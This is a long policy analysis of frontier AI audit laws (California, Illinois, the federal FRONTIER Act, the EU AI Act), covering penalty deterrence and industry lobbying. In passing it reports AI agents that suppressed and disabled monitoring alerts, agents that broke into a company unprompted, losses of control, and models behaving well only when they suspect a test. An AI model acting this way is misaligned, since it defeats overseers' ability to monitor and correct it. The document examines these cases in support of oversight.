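Four modest reasons add up to a strong one only if they are unlikely to all fail together. If four independent checks each miss a hidden problem half the time, all four miss it one time in 16. If they share a blind spot, for example because the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, all four could miss the problem half the time. A reviewer who sees the argument laid out this way knows to examine whether the checks share a blind spot.

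Safety cases suit duties that can't be reduced to a checklist, but they are slow to review. Anthropic's report runs to 186 pages, all written by the company with an interest in passing, and there is no agreed standard for what passes. An auditor could reasonably check whether the evidence exists and supports each claim. A regulator, or an assessor whom the law authorizes to do so, should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

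### Continuous monitoring

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as governance, look again after a major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor whatever changes daily. For example, the software could send an alert when a 41st account gains access to Tamarind's weights.

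Auditing safety duties requires records that companies make as events happen. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argues that without these records and truly independent verification, oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its computing work, including the chip-hours each job used, and that auditors check the log. They designed this to verify a slowdown in AI development, but the same logs could help show whether a model had crossed a computing threshold. They concede that the basic version wouldn't hold up against a company determined to cheat, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

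Monitoring produces far more material than people can read. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, a first scan flagged 9.2 million, and the company used Claude to review those. That was probably the only practical option in the time available, but an outside auditor shouldn't rely solely on a company's own model to decide whether that company's models have misbehaved. Permanent connections to a developer's systems would also give spies another way in.

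### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50, from standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. Engineers use "standard" in a different sense. A rule is easy to audit because it defines in advance what counts as a breach. Under a standard, someone decides afterwards whether there was a breach, based on the facts of the case.

Rules for AI go out of date quickly. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning they could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. If a law had named those tests, companies could have kept running them every year and learned very little. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a wider dilemma in which acting too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed.

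A standard such as reasonable care stays relevant longer than a specific rule, because what counts as reasonable in 2028 can depend on what developers know by then. But it is hard to audit, and a developer can't be sure in advance that it has complied. Illinois introduces some of this uncertainty even when a company's promises are precise, by asking auditors whether the company has "substantially complied".

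Legislators should write specific rules for security, records, deadlines and the reporting of tests, which compliance auditors can check, and let a regulator update them without a new statute. The test of whether a model is safe enough to release should remain a broad standard, applied by a public body or licensed assessor with the power to demand evidence. Developers could then follow every rule and still fail the standard, and they will object to that. But without the standard, a company could comply with all the rules and release a model that its own engineers thought was dangerous.

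## Whether the penalties and powers would change a developer's behaviour

A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million every 26 minutes, so a penalty of that size is unlikely to deter it. Daily penalties or a fine based on revenue could, but only if officials have a reasonable chance of finding the breach. An order to stop using a model could cost the company more than any of these fines, but officials would have to issue it on less certain evidence, and they could misuse the power.

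### When a breach pays

The usual starting point is an analysis of crime that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968. In its simplest form, breaking a rule pays when

G > p × F

G is what the company gains by breaking the rule, such as money saved or earlier sales. F is the penalty, and p is the chance that the company pays it. p is lower than the chance that somebody notices the breach, because the state still has to bring a case and win.

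Larch is an imaginary developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue. In its framework, Larch commits to having a second AI model check everything its AI agents do inside the company. The checks use $500,000 worth of computing power a day. During a chip shortage, managers switch them off for 60 days and save $30 million. If the penalty is $60 million and Larch has a 10 percent chance of paying it, the expected penalty is $6 million, so Larch gains $24 million on average from the breach. It would break even if the chance were 50 percent, which is the gain (G) divided by the penalty (F).

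The formula treats a company as a single person making a calculation, but the managers who switched off the checks might earn a bonus for launching on time while shareholders pay the fine. Many breaches are mistakes, which a penalty can prevent only by leading the company to spend more on compliance.

The formula also leaves out harm to everyone else. If switching off the checks created a 1 percent chance of $10 billion in damage, the expected harm would be $100 million, but Larch would count only its own $30 million gain. The California Attorney General's office similarly argues in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit against OpenAI, that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from the company's experiments.

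### One breach under four regimes

The table gives the maximum penalty for Larch's 60 days without checks, assuming that this breaks the rules of all four regimes, that the checks were off for three models, and that Larch has no earlier violations.

| Regime | One continuous breach | If each day counts | If each model counts | What the text provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | $60 million | $3 million | No rule for counting violations |
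| Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million | $178 million | $7 million | No rule for counting; later violations cost up to $3 million each |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | $60 million | $60 million | $180 million | Each day counts; no rule for models |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | $600 million | $600 million | A ceiling of 3 percent of turnover; duration affects the amount |

If California or Illinois counted only one violation, Larch would gain $29 million by not complying, even if it were certain to be caught. The $10 million maximum in SB 53's earlier drafts wouldn't have deterred it either. Under the FRONTIER Act, complying would be cheaper only if Larch thought it had at least a 50 percent chance of paying the maximum penalty, while under the EU AI Act a 5 percent chance would be enough.

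The state laws could become much stronger if courts counted each day of a violation separately, but Larch would have two good arguments against that. Both acts tie the penalty to the severity of the violation, so a judge could already consider how long the violation lasted. The Illinois act also sets a daily penalty of $1,000 in its registration section but has no daily counting in its section on safety penalties, and a court could reasonably conclude that the General Assembly left it out deliberately.

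The Illinois figure of $178 million also depends on treating the second day as a "subsequent" violation. If the higher cap applied only after a court had punished a first violation, the penalty for 60 days would be at most $60 million. If a court counted every day separately for every model, the penalty could reach $538 million, close to the EU's ceiling, but a court seems unlikely to go that far.

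False statements raise the same problem. Suppose Larch falsely assured the public ten times that its checks were running. If each statement counted as a separate violation, the maximum would be $10 million in California and $28 million in Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would penalize false statements only in certain documents. It covers statements in a transparency report that the developer knew were inaccurate or misleading, false information in registration statements, and material misrepresentations or omissions in the reports that the biggest developers must file after an outside assessment. An executive could say something false in an interview without breaching any of these clauses, though other laws against deception would still apply. The EU's article on fines covers misleading answers to the Commission but doesn't mention misleading the public.

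The way a law counts violations also affects how long a breach lasts. If the penalty for 60 days is no higher than the penalty for one, Larch has little financial reason to switch the checks back on after the first day. With a daily penalty, it would owe more for each day it left them off.

The EU has the most suitable formula for a company of this size. It also requires the European Commission to make its fines "dissuasive", which the American texts do not. But the Commission has to prove intent or negligence, which would be easy if managers had deliberately switched off a safeguard and harder if the company had misunderstood a test result. The Commission also rarely has reason to impose the maximum fine for a first breach, so the 5 percent figure is optimistic.

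### How likely Larch is to be caught

Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that someone notices the missing checks, a 50 percent chance each that this person tells the authorities and that officials then pursue the case, and a 60 percent chance that they win. The overall chance of a penalty is then 6 percent. The expected fine would be at most $36 million in the EU, barely more than Larch saved, and $3.6 million under the FRONTIER Act.

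Incident reports would probably not reveal the breach. Larch hurt nobody, and switching off a safeguard isn't an incident under the state laws. The FRONTIER Act would require a report if an unchecked agent escaped Larch's control, but not just because the checks were off. Larch's regular summaries of internal risk for California might not reveal the breach either, because a 60-day breach could begin and end between two summaries.

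Larch's safety engineers would be much more likely to notice. SB 53 requires a large developer to share reports from its anonymous internal channel with its officers and directors at least every quarter, unless the report accuses them. This makes it harder for directors to claim that they knew nothing. An employee who goes to the state is protected from retaliation but gets no reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, by contrast, pays informants 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases above $1 million. At those rates, a $1 million penalty would earn an informant at most $300,000, which might not persuade an engineer with several million dollars in company shares to report.

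An audit would make a penalty much more likely, because the auditor could ask for the computing logs. Suppose Illinois's audits raised the chance of a penalty from 5 to 60 percent. If Larch's breach counted as one violation, the expected penalty would rise from $50,000 to $600,000, still only 2 percent of what Larch saved. If each day counted as a separate violation and the higher cap applied, the expected penalty would rise from about $9 million to $107 million. Better detection would therefore achieve very little through fines unless Illinois courts counted each day separately, though a published audit finding could hurt Larch in other ways.

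Outside researchers are good at noticing missing documents, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI, but they couldn't see whether Larch's checks were running. A victim may notice something the developer would rather keep private, but only if the breach harms someone.

California's suit offers the best available clue to how much outsiders miss. Xinhua reports that, by the state's count, OpenAI had publicly disclosed at most about a third of the losses of control it acknowledged to investigators. This suggests that public information is a poor guide to what happens inside a developer. The figure isn't a detection rate for legal breaches, since many of these incidents may have broken no frontier AI rule.

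Even the developer may not know that a reportable event has occurred. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A larger fine for failing to report an event won't help much if the company's own software has hidden the event from it.

### Money and staff for enforcement

The chance of being caught depends heavily on who enforces the law. Under New York City's hiring law, for example, the state Comptroller's staff found far more problems than the city had at the same companies. Frontier AI cases would be harder, because officials would need engineers who can read training logs as well as lawyers.

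SB 53 appropriates no money for the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services to enforce it. California officials estimated that an early version of the state's auditor register alone would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

Illinois charges large developers fees to cover the emergency management agency's costs of administering the state's act. But only the Attorney General can sue for the million-dollar penalties, and the act gives that office no share of the fees. Penalties go into a fund for payments from the Attorney General's cases, but only after the state has won. A suit against Larch might cost the state $5 million in lawyers and experts, for a penalty of at most $1 million. An office with limited staff has less reason to bring such a case, so a low cap can reduce a developer's chance of being sued as well as the amount it would pay.

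The FRONTIER Act's fees could cover the cost of registering developers, but the bill authorizes no budget for reviewing reports, licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs) or preparing emergency orders. The discussion draft it came from would have given the federal AI standards office $100 million a year. The bill would require Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, to report each year on the number and capacity of IVOs, but not on the number and capacity of the officials who would oversee them.

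Sharing the work among states could help. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, announces that Pennsylvania is joining a coalition of 15 states seeking answers about the Hugging Face breach. Pennsylvania has no frontier AI law of its own, so such a coalition can also include states that rely on their general powers.

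In the EU, the chance of a fine depends on the date as well as on staffing. The AI Office's powers do not extend to older models until August 2027, as the trade news site PPC Land also notes, so the chance of a fine over one of those models before then is effectively zero.

### Stopping a model before it does harm

Officials have to prove a past violation to fine Larch, and the logs would show whether the checks were on. Stopping a model before it causes a disaster requires officials to predict what it might do, often from tests that measure its abilities poorly.

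| Measure | Who decides | What the decision requires | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety penalty under the three state laws | Court | Proof of a past breach | Doesn't apply |
| EU interim measure | European Commission | An urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach | None stated |
| EU restriction, withdrawal or recall | European Commission | That the measure is "necessary and appropriate" | None stated |
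| Provisional order, FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary view that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days |
| Final order, FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with its factual basis | 90 days, renewable |

The EU's interim measures became available on 10 August 2026, when the procedural rules took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

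A stopping order could be a very strong deterrent. If one model brought in 60 percent of Larch's revenue, a 45-day suspension would cost it about $1.5 billion in sales, two and a half times the maximum EU fine. But the FRONTIER Act allows an order only when there is an imminent catastrophic risk, so the threat of an order would do little to prevent a breach that made a catastrophe only slightly more likely.

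Larch would also lose more by obeying a suspension than by paying the basic penalty for defying it. The model brings in about $33 million a day, while the maximum civil penalty is $10 million per violation per day. The threat of prison for willful violations should be a stronger deterrent, since executives can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. The U.S. House of Representatives' text also requires a court to issue an injunction once the government shows a violation, even without proof of irreparable harm.

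A mistaken order would impose the same $1.5 billion loss on a company that had done nothing wrong, and the bill offers no compensation. Customers would suffer too, especially a hospital or a software firm that had built its systems around the model. The bill lets the Secretary limit the harm by restricting only certain users, purposes or ways of accessing the model. If officials were worried about the model giving help with pathogens, they could block biology questions and leave the coding tools running.

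Political misuse is harder to prevent. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls in a way that forced Anthropic to withdraw a model, so the worry is realistic. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary who wanted to punish a company or help its competitor could issue a provisional order just before a launch. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but wouldn't need that official's agreement.

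The bill includes several protections. The Secretary must send every order to congressional committees within three days, state what would end it, and answer a developer's request to lift it within 14 days. A second provisional order against the same activity requires materially different facts. But the Secretary has to publish only final orders, not provisional ones. A final order needs a technical assessment only if the Secretary has already published relevant methods, and the bill never requires the Secretary to publish any. Congress should require the Secretary to publish them, because an official who has to apply a published test has less room to invent a danger.

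Even then, an official could threaten an order in private. A company might agree to drop a lawsuit or supply a model to the government rather than risk a $1.5 billion loss, and Congress and the courts would have no order to review. Any strong power to stop a developer has this serious drawback. It is probably worth accepting for models that could kill thousands of people, since a fine afterwards would help none of them, but such a power is a poor way to enforce paperwork requirements.

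### Costs that fines leave out

Xinhua reports that by late August 2026, OpenAI was setting up more isolated test environments, tightening its agents' internet access and adding monitoring. California didn't announce its investigation until September, and no court had fined the company. Reputation, worried customers and fear of future lawsuits may have played a part, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each mattered. The attack was also public and had a well-known victim, so a quiet breach like Larch's would create much less pressure.

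Contracts could turn an audit finding into lost revenue. A bank's contract, for example, might let it cancel if Larch breaks its safety framework. If such clauses covered 1 percent of Larch's revenue, it could lose $200 million a year, or 200 times a single Californian penalty. This works only if customers have other good models to choose from and care about risks that mostly fall on other people.

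Insurers could refuse to cover a developer with a bad audit, or charge it more. They assess risks before a disaster, which courts rarely do. But a company insured against the harm it causes may be less careful, and no insurer is likely to cover the full cost of a catastrophe.

Securities law protects investors rather than the public, but it can still punish false safety claims. If Larch were worth $500 billion and its shares fell 2 percent when investors learned that it had lied about its safety checks, those investors would lose $10 billion and might sue. The state AI laws don't count that loss as property damage, but it would certainly matter to Larch's directors.

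Ordinary lawsuits can reach conduct that the frontier laws miss. Fischer, in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, reports the state's claim that the company suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived users. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* explains that the state treats ChatGPT as a defective product and cites a mass shooting at Florida State University and failures to protect children. The suit came weeks before OpenAI's planned public share sale. Naming Altman personally also addresses one gap in the formula, because it puts a decision-maker at risk as well as the shareholders.

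California is asking for OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations as well as penalties. Taking the profits would reduce G directly, but it would deter less than it might seem to. If the state took back Larch's $30 million only when it caught the company, and added a $1 million penalty, the breach would still be profitable on average unless the chance of being caught were above about 97 percent. Returning the gain leaves a company roughly where it started, so a substantial penalty is also needed to make the breach unprofitable on average.

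Damages for injury can be far larger than any of these sums, and they rise with the harm. But victims have to show that the developer caused their loss, and a company can't pay more than it has. If Larch, worth $500 billion, contributed to a $2 trillion disaster, victims could recover at most about a quarter of their losses, even if they all won in court.

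## What developers, trade groups and safety advocates argued for

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024, but in September 2026 it supported the parts of the FRONTIER Act that would require outside assessments of the largest developers. Anthropic came to favor mandatory audits earlier, but it has usually wanted little government direction to go with them. The big technology trade groups still opposed an audit mandate in 2026. Safety advocates, who settled for a California law without audits in 2025, are now sponsoring a bill that would put state-assigned evaluators inside AI companies.

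### The fight over SB 1047

Most opponents attacked SB 1047 as a whole rather than its audit clause. On 26 March 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce sent senators a coalition letter arguing that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety and that a state law would add to the confusion (CalChamber, 2024). Google predicted that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Y Combinator and more than 130 startup founders warned that its vague language could "kill California tech" (Local News Matters). According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, a legislative analysis listed Google as opposed unless amended, Meta as having "concerns", and IBM as fully opposed.

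The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about the bill's whistleblower protections in their long letters to lawmakers. This matters because employees and auditors were the state's best hope of learning about a breach before anyone got hurt.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, argued that auditors would have no standard metrics for AI safety, that audits would be expensive for startups, and that competitors could obtain confidential audit reports through a public records request.

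OpenAI (2024) wrote to Senator Scott Wiener on 21 August that it supported the bill's focus on safety but wanted Congress and federal agencies to regulate frontier models. It argued that state laws would form a patchwork and could drive engineers out of California. The letter doesn't mention audits. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That is nearly right, since OpenAI objected to having the state's Attorney General and a state board enforce the rules, but not to what the rules required.

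The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply with it. *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024) also describes a letter in which two former OpenAI employees said that OpenAI was opposing requirements it mostly claimed to follow voluntarily. OpenAI said they had mischaracterized its position.

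### Changes that match a company's request

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) offered to support SB 1047 if legislators made a long list of changes. The table compares its main requests with the amendments that Calvin described three weeks later.

| Anthropic's request | Result in August 2024 |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Done, though an existing agency took over its main tasks |
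| Make the quality of a developer's safety protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Done |
| Remove the threat of perjury | Done |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing of computing power | Done |
| Stop expecting developers to specify every test before training | Done; developers would record their tests before release |
| Limit penalties before any harm to three situations | Penalties limited even further |
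| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | Not done |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Not done |

Wiener said publicly that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from Anthropic, so the company clearly influenced the bill. Crediting Anthropic with any single change is harder. Andreessen Horowitz had also attacked the perjury clause, as had Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, and Calvin attributes the pricing change to complaints from startups as well as larger companies.

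Legislators limited penalties more than Anthropic had asked them to. In its letter, Anthropic proposed letting the state act before any harm occurred if a company failed to implement its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. The amended bill generally allowed civil penalties before harm only in the last case.

The audit duty grew stronger over the same period. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed yearly audits from 2028, and the final text moved the start to 2026 and made the rules for auditors binding. Anthropic's July list doesn't mention the audit duty. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but it worried that auditors might neglect "the core safety aspects" if the state badly implemented the requirement to check compliance with everything in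 the bill, including the duty of reasonable care.

Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. The veto is poor evidence that OpenAI's arguments persuaded him, because he accepted in his veto message that California might have to act on national security risks if Congress didn't.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, looks a lot like what Anthropic requested in July 2024. Developers choose the content of their own safety plans, face penalties for lying about or not following them, and have 15 days to report most incidents. This suggests that Anthropic influenced the bill but doesn't prove it, since Wiener presented the bill as carrying out the recommendations of Newsom's expert group. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, but asked that regulators be able to update the rules as AI develops.

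The evidence about why audits were removed from other bills is mixed. A California committee recorded that legislators cut SB 53's audit to satisfy opponents, but didn't name them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says the audit in New York's RAISE Act was removed after negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence". That is plausible, but the center doesn't identify a letter, a meeting or a company, and it wrongly says that New York had passed the audit requirement before removing it.

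### From SB 53 to Illinois

By March 2025, top AI companies had stopped "begging for regulation" and were talking about growth and beating China, according to Axios (2025) in its report on an interview with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Advocates accepted the provisions they could get. Encode, a youth-founded group that campaigns for AI safeguards, sponsored SB 53 even though the bill passed without an audit requirement.

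Other advocates feared that Congress would copy California's SB 53 and displace stronger state laws. In November 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a short paper against using SB 53 as the federal standard. It listed four gaps: no systematic way to verify compliance, no minimum standard for a company's commitments, no power for an agency to update the rules, and no emergency response. A developer that found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale would have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. The group accepted that a state could tolerate some of these gaps, because California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct a law quickly. Congress often takes years to correct one, even when most members agree.

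The White House wanted states to stay out of AI regulation. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported in June 2026 that Illinois and other states were going ahead six months after President Trump warned against state AI rules. But Trump did not oppose all government control. That month his administration set up a voluntary review of new models, and its use of export controls took one of Anthropic's models off the market.

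In Illinois, the two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed SB 315 before it passed the legislature in May 2026, as Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. But three trade groups, NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), opposed it. When Governor Pritzker signed the bill in July, he blamed the lack of a similar federal law on politicians who were "captive to special interests", as Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

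### OpenAI's change of position

Axios (2026) paraphrased Lehane as still arguing in May 2026 that AI companies needed light regulation. On 3 June, OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda that supported the three state laws and asked Congress to require a federal office to build a system of independent assessment. The agenda also backed preemption of state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework existed.

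Three months later, OpenAI asked for much more. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national requirements for independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. He also endorsed California's SB 813 and AB 1405, the two bills on auditors. On 15 September, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that Lehane supported the assessment provisions of the FRONTIER Act. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate of this kind.

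Lehane wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some bills because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. The July break-in at Hugging Face may also have contributed, but it can't explain the whole change, because OpenAI had endorsed Illinois's audit mandate two months earlier. The growing number of bills that OpenAI had to respond to may have been another factor. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, reported on 5 September that the company was expanding its policy team.

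Two details make the change look a little smaller. OpenAI endorsed the Californian bills only after they had passed the legislature, when its support could no longer affect their wording and the company gave up very little by offering it. Lehane also writes that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, without mentioning that the company opposed it as a bill.

In a December 2026 white paper, Microsoft called for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and for government evaluation of advanced models, according to Newsweek. Under that approach, officials rather than private auditors would check the models. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that governments would have to define a safe frontier in law in 2027.

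### What else was in the package

A company can support audits and still want other parts of a law to be weaker. Anthropic's leaked draft bill of October 2026, for example, would have kept outside evaluators but let them certify themselves. It would also have overridden much of state law. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company, known for promoting safety, as suddenly on the defensive, and Stanciuc quoted one reaction as "viscerally angry".

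Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He wrote that the company had said since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. He added that the draft included preemption partly because some members of Congress are reluctant to vote for a bill that doesn't limit regulation somewhere. He said Anthropic would revise the draft to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

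Mowshowitz replied that the draft fell well short of a very strong standard. Hashim thought it read like business interests winning out over safety concerns. Nobody outside the company can be sure about its motive, but the objection to accepting preemption in exchange for a federal law is sound regardless. The federal law has to be better than the state laws it replaces.

| Party | Mandatory audits or outside assessment | State or federal law | Penalties and liability |
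|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Backed Illinois's audit and the FRONTIER Act's assessments (2026) | Preemption once a comprehensive federal framework exists (June 2026) | "Enforceable accountability", with no amounts (June 2026) |
| Anthropic | Worried about SB 1047's audit (2024); backed Illinois's (2026) | Narrow preemption, for a very strong federal standard (October 2026) | Few penalties before harm, more liability after it (July 2024) |
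| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed SB 1047's audit (2024) | Called SB 1047 an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce (2024) | Opposed SB 1047's penalties and new liability (2024) |
| NetChoice, CCIA, Chamber of Progress | Opposed Illinois's audit (2026) | NetChoice and CCIA published coalition letters against SB 1047; CCIA's called AI safety a federal matter (2024) | Chamber of Progress opposed SB 1047's perjury clause (2024) |
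| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Wanted verification in any federal law (2025) | Opposed SB 53 as the federal standard (2025) | Wanted recourse against companies that fail to protect the public (2025) |
| Encode, Secure AI Project | Sponsor state-assigned evaluators in California's AB 1 (December 2026) | Pursuing state law while Congress debates | Sponsor emergency powers to suspend models (December 2026) |

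The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act combined licensed assessors with three years of broad preemption and drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### Whether it is too early for audits

In 2024, eight members of Congress from California argued that standardized AI evaluations were premature because federal agencies were still developing the standards. Two years later, the trade groups similarly argued against Illinois's bill on the grounds that certified auditors, established methods and accepted safety standards didn't exist yet.

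The NYU Stern researchers reply that Illinois doesn't require audits until 2028, that the mandate will encourage people to become auditors, and that auditors only have to check whether a company kept its own promises. The last point is the strongest, since an auditor can read access logs without a settled science of AI risk. The argument that the mandate will attract enough auditors is weaker. If 12 developers each paid $2 million a year, the total would be $24 million, which might support a few specialist firms but not a large competitive market.

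Anthropic's complaint about SB 1047 is harder to answer, because an auditor judging reasonable care must decide what a careful developer would do, and developers disagree about that. The complaint also applies to the FRONTIER Act's assessors, though officials would have to approve their methods before licensing them.

### Checking before harm or punishing afterwards

Anthropic's main argument in July 2024 was that AI safety was such a young field that there was a substantial risk officials would be wrong about which precautions work. Its own leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety policy, and the first product launch under that policy still uncovered many ambiguities. Anthropic wanted the state to let companies experiment, but to punish dishonesty and hold a developer liable if a defect in its safety plan contributed to a catastrophe.

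The letter added that this should appeal to honest skeptics, who could "choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in" at their own peril. But other people would bear most of the peril. A company that wrongly dismissed the risk of an engineered pathogen might go bankrupt, and many thousands of people might die. Liability doesn't deter the companies that most need checking, because they don't believe the disaster could happen.

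Anthropic's case for light regulation should be getting weaker by the company's own timetable. In August 2024 it told Newsom that prescriptive rules could make more sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. Two years had passed by August 2026, and Anthropic's draft bill that autumn still gave officials no power to set standards for evaluators. The company could fairly say that the practices haven't matured as it had hoped, but that doesn't justify ruling out standards indefinitely.

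A cruder version of the argument held that there was no harm to prevent. In its coalition letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047, NetChoice (2024) called the harms the bill targeted "theoretical" and cited research claiming that language models can't acquire new skills independently. The first claim still stands, in that nobody has yet caused mass casualties with a frontier model. The claim about skills has held up badly, because hundreds of AI agents have since broken into a real company without anyone telling them to.

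### Secrets and conflicting state rules

On 2 August 2024, Andreessen Horowitz wrote that it feared rivals would obtain audit reports through public records requests. That fear was reasonable at the time, but SB 1047's final text later exempted the full reports from the public records law, and Illinois's act has a similar exemption. Lehane still prefers federal to state assessment, partly because Congress could set one security standard for everyone who handles sensitive material. That seems right, but it is a reason to secure audits properly rather than to go without them.

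Almost every opponent in 2024 worried that states would pass conflicting rules. This has mostly not happened so far, because New York and Illinois copied much of California's wording. Some differences remain. For example, Illinois lets developers withhold documents that California wants auditors to keep for ten years. OpenAI, which once raised the same objection, now praises "reverse federalism", in which states agree on common rules that Congress later adopts. This works only while the states keep copying each other, and California's new bills would make its rules very different from those of the other two.

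Waiting for Congress also has a downside. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that federal rules would be better in theory, but that it doubted Congress would act in time. More than two years later, Congress still hasn't passed a frontier safety law.

### Small firms, incumbents and liability shields

Andreessen Horowitz disputed Wiener's claim that SB 1047 would spare startups by covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train. It argued that many AI startups had raised more than that, and that the bill might also cover people who merely modified a large model. In the first argument, the firm confused the money a company has raised with the cost of training one model. The August amendments addressed the second by exempting anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning. The laws that states eventually passed do more to spare startups, because their heaviest duties apply only to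 developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

The claim that safety rules protect incumbents has become more plausible since 2024. The firm argued then that large companies have "armies of lawyers" for compliance work, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce defended open-source models as a way for smaller companies to compete. Transformer could reply that no big technology company publicly supported SB 1047, which would be surprising if the bill were designed to protect them. That reply no longer works, because two of the leading developers endorsed Illinois's law. *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'* (Reed, 2026) reports the resulting complaint in its headline. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

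An audit requirement would probably hurt companies just above the threshold most. If an audit cost $3 million, a developer with $600 million in revenue would spend 0.5 percent of its revenue on it, while one with $20 billion would spend 0.015 percent. The larger company would have an advantage, but a small one compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Startups below the threshold would pay nothing, so the law would help them compete with bigger rivals. Legislators could remove most of the larger company's advantage by charging for audits in proportion to revenue.

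Another worry is that a company could use a clean audit to protect itself from liability in court. The presumption of reasonable care in an early version of SB 813 came close to allowing this. The best argument for such protection is that it gives companies a reason to volunteer for audits that no law requires. That argument no longer applies once audits are mandatory, as they will be in Illinois.

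### Money in politics

Much of the known campaign money has gone toward influencing AI policy in general rather than audits. Leading the Future, a political fund that favors a single national framework over state rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November 2025 it picked as its first target Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had introduced the RAISE Act. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

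These are early figures, so the totals for the 2026 elections were probably much higher. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave as an individual, so the company could endorse Illinois's law while he helped fund opponents of state regulation.

The spending totals are weak evidence about particular clauses. Companies that lobby in California or Washington must report what they spend and which bills they lobbied on, but they don't have to divide the total between bills, let alone between an audit requirement and a penalty cap. The letters are better evidence because they at least show what each company asked for, and readers can compare those requests with what legislators did next.
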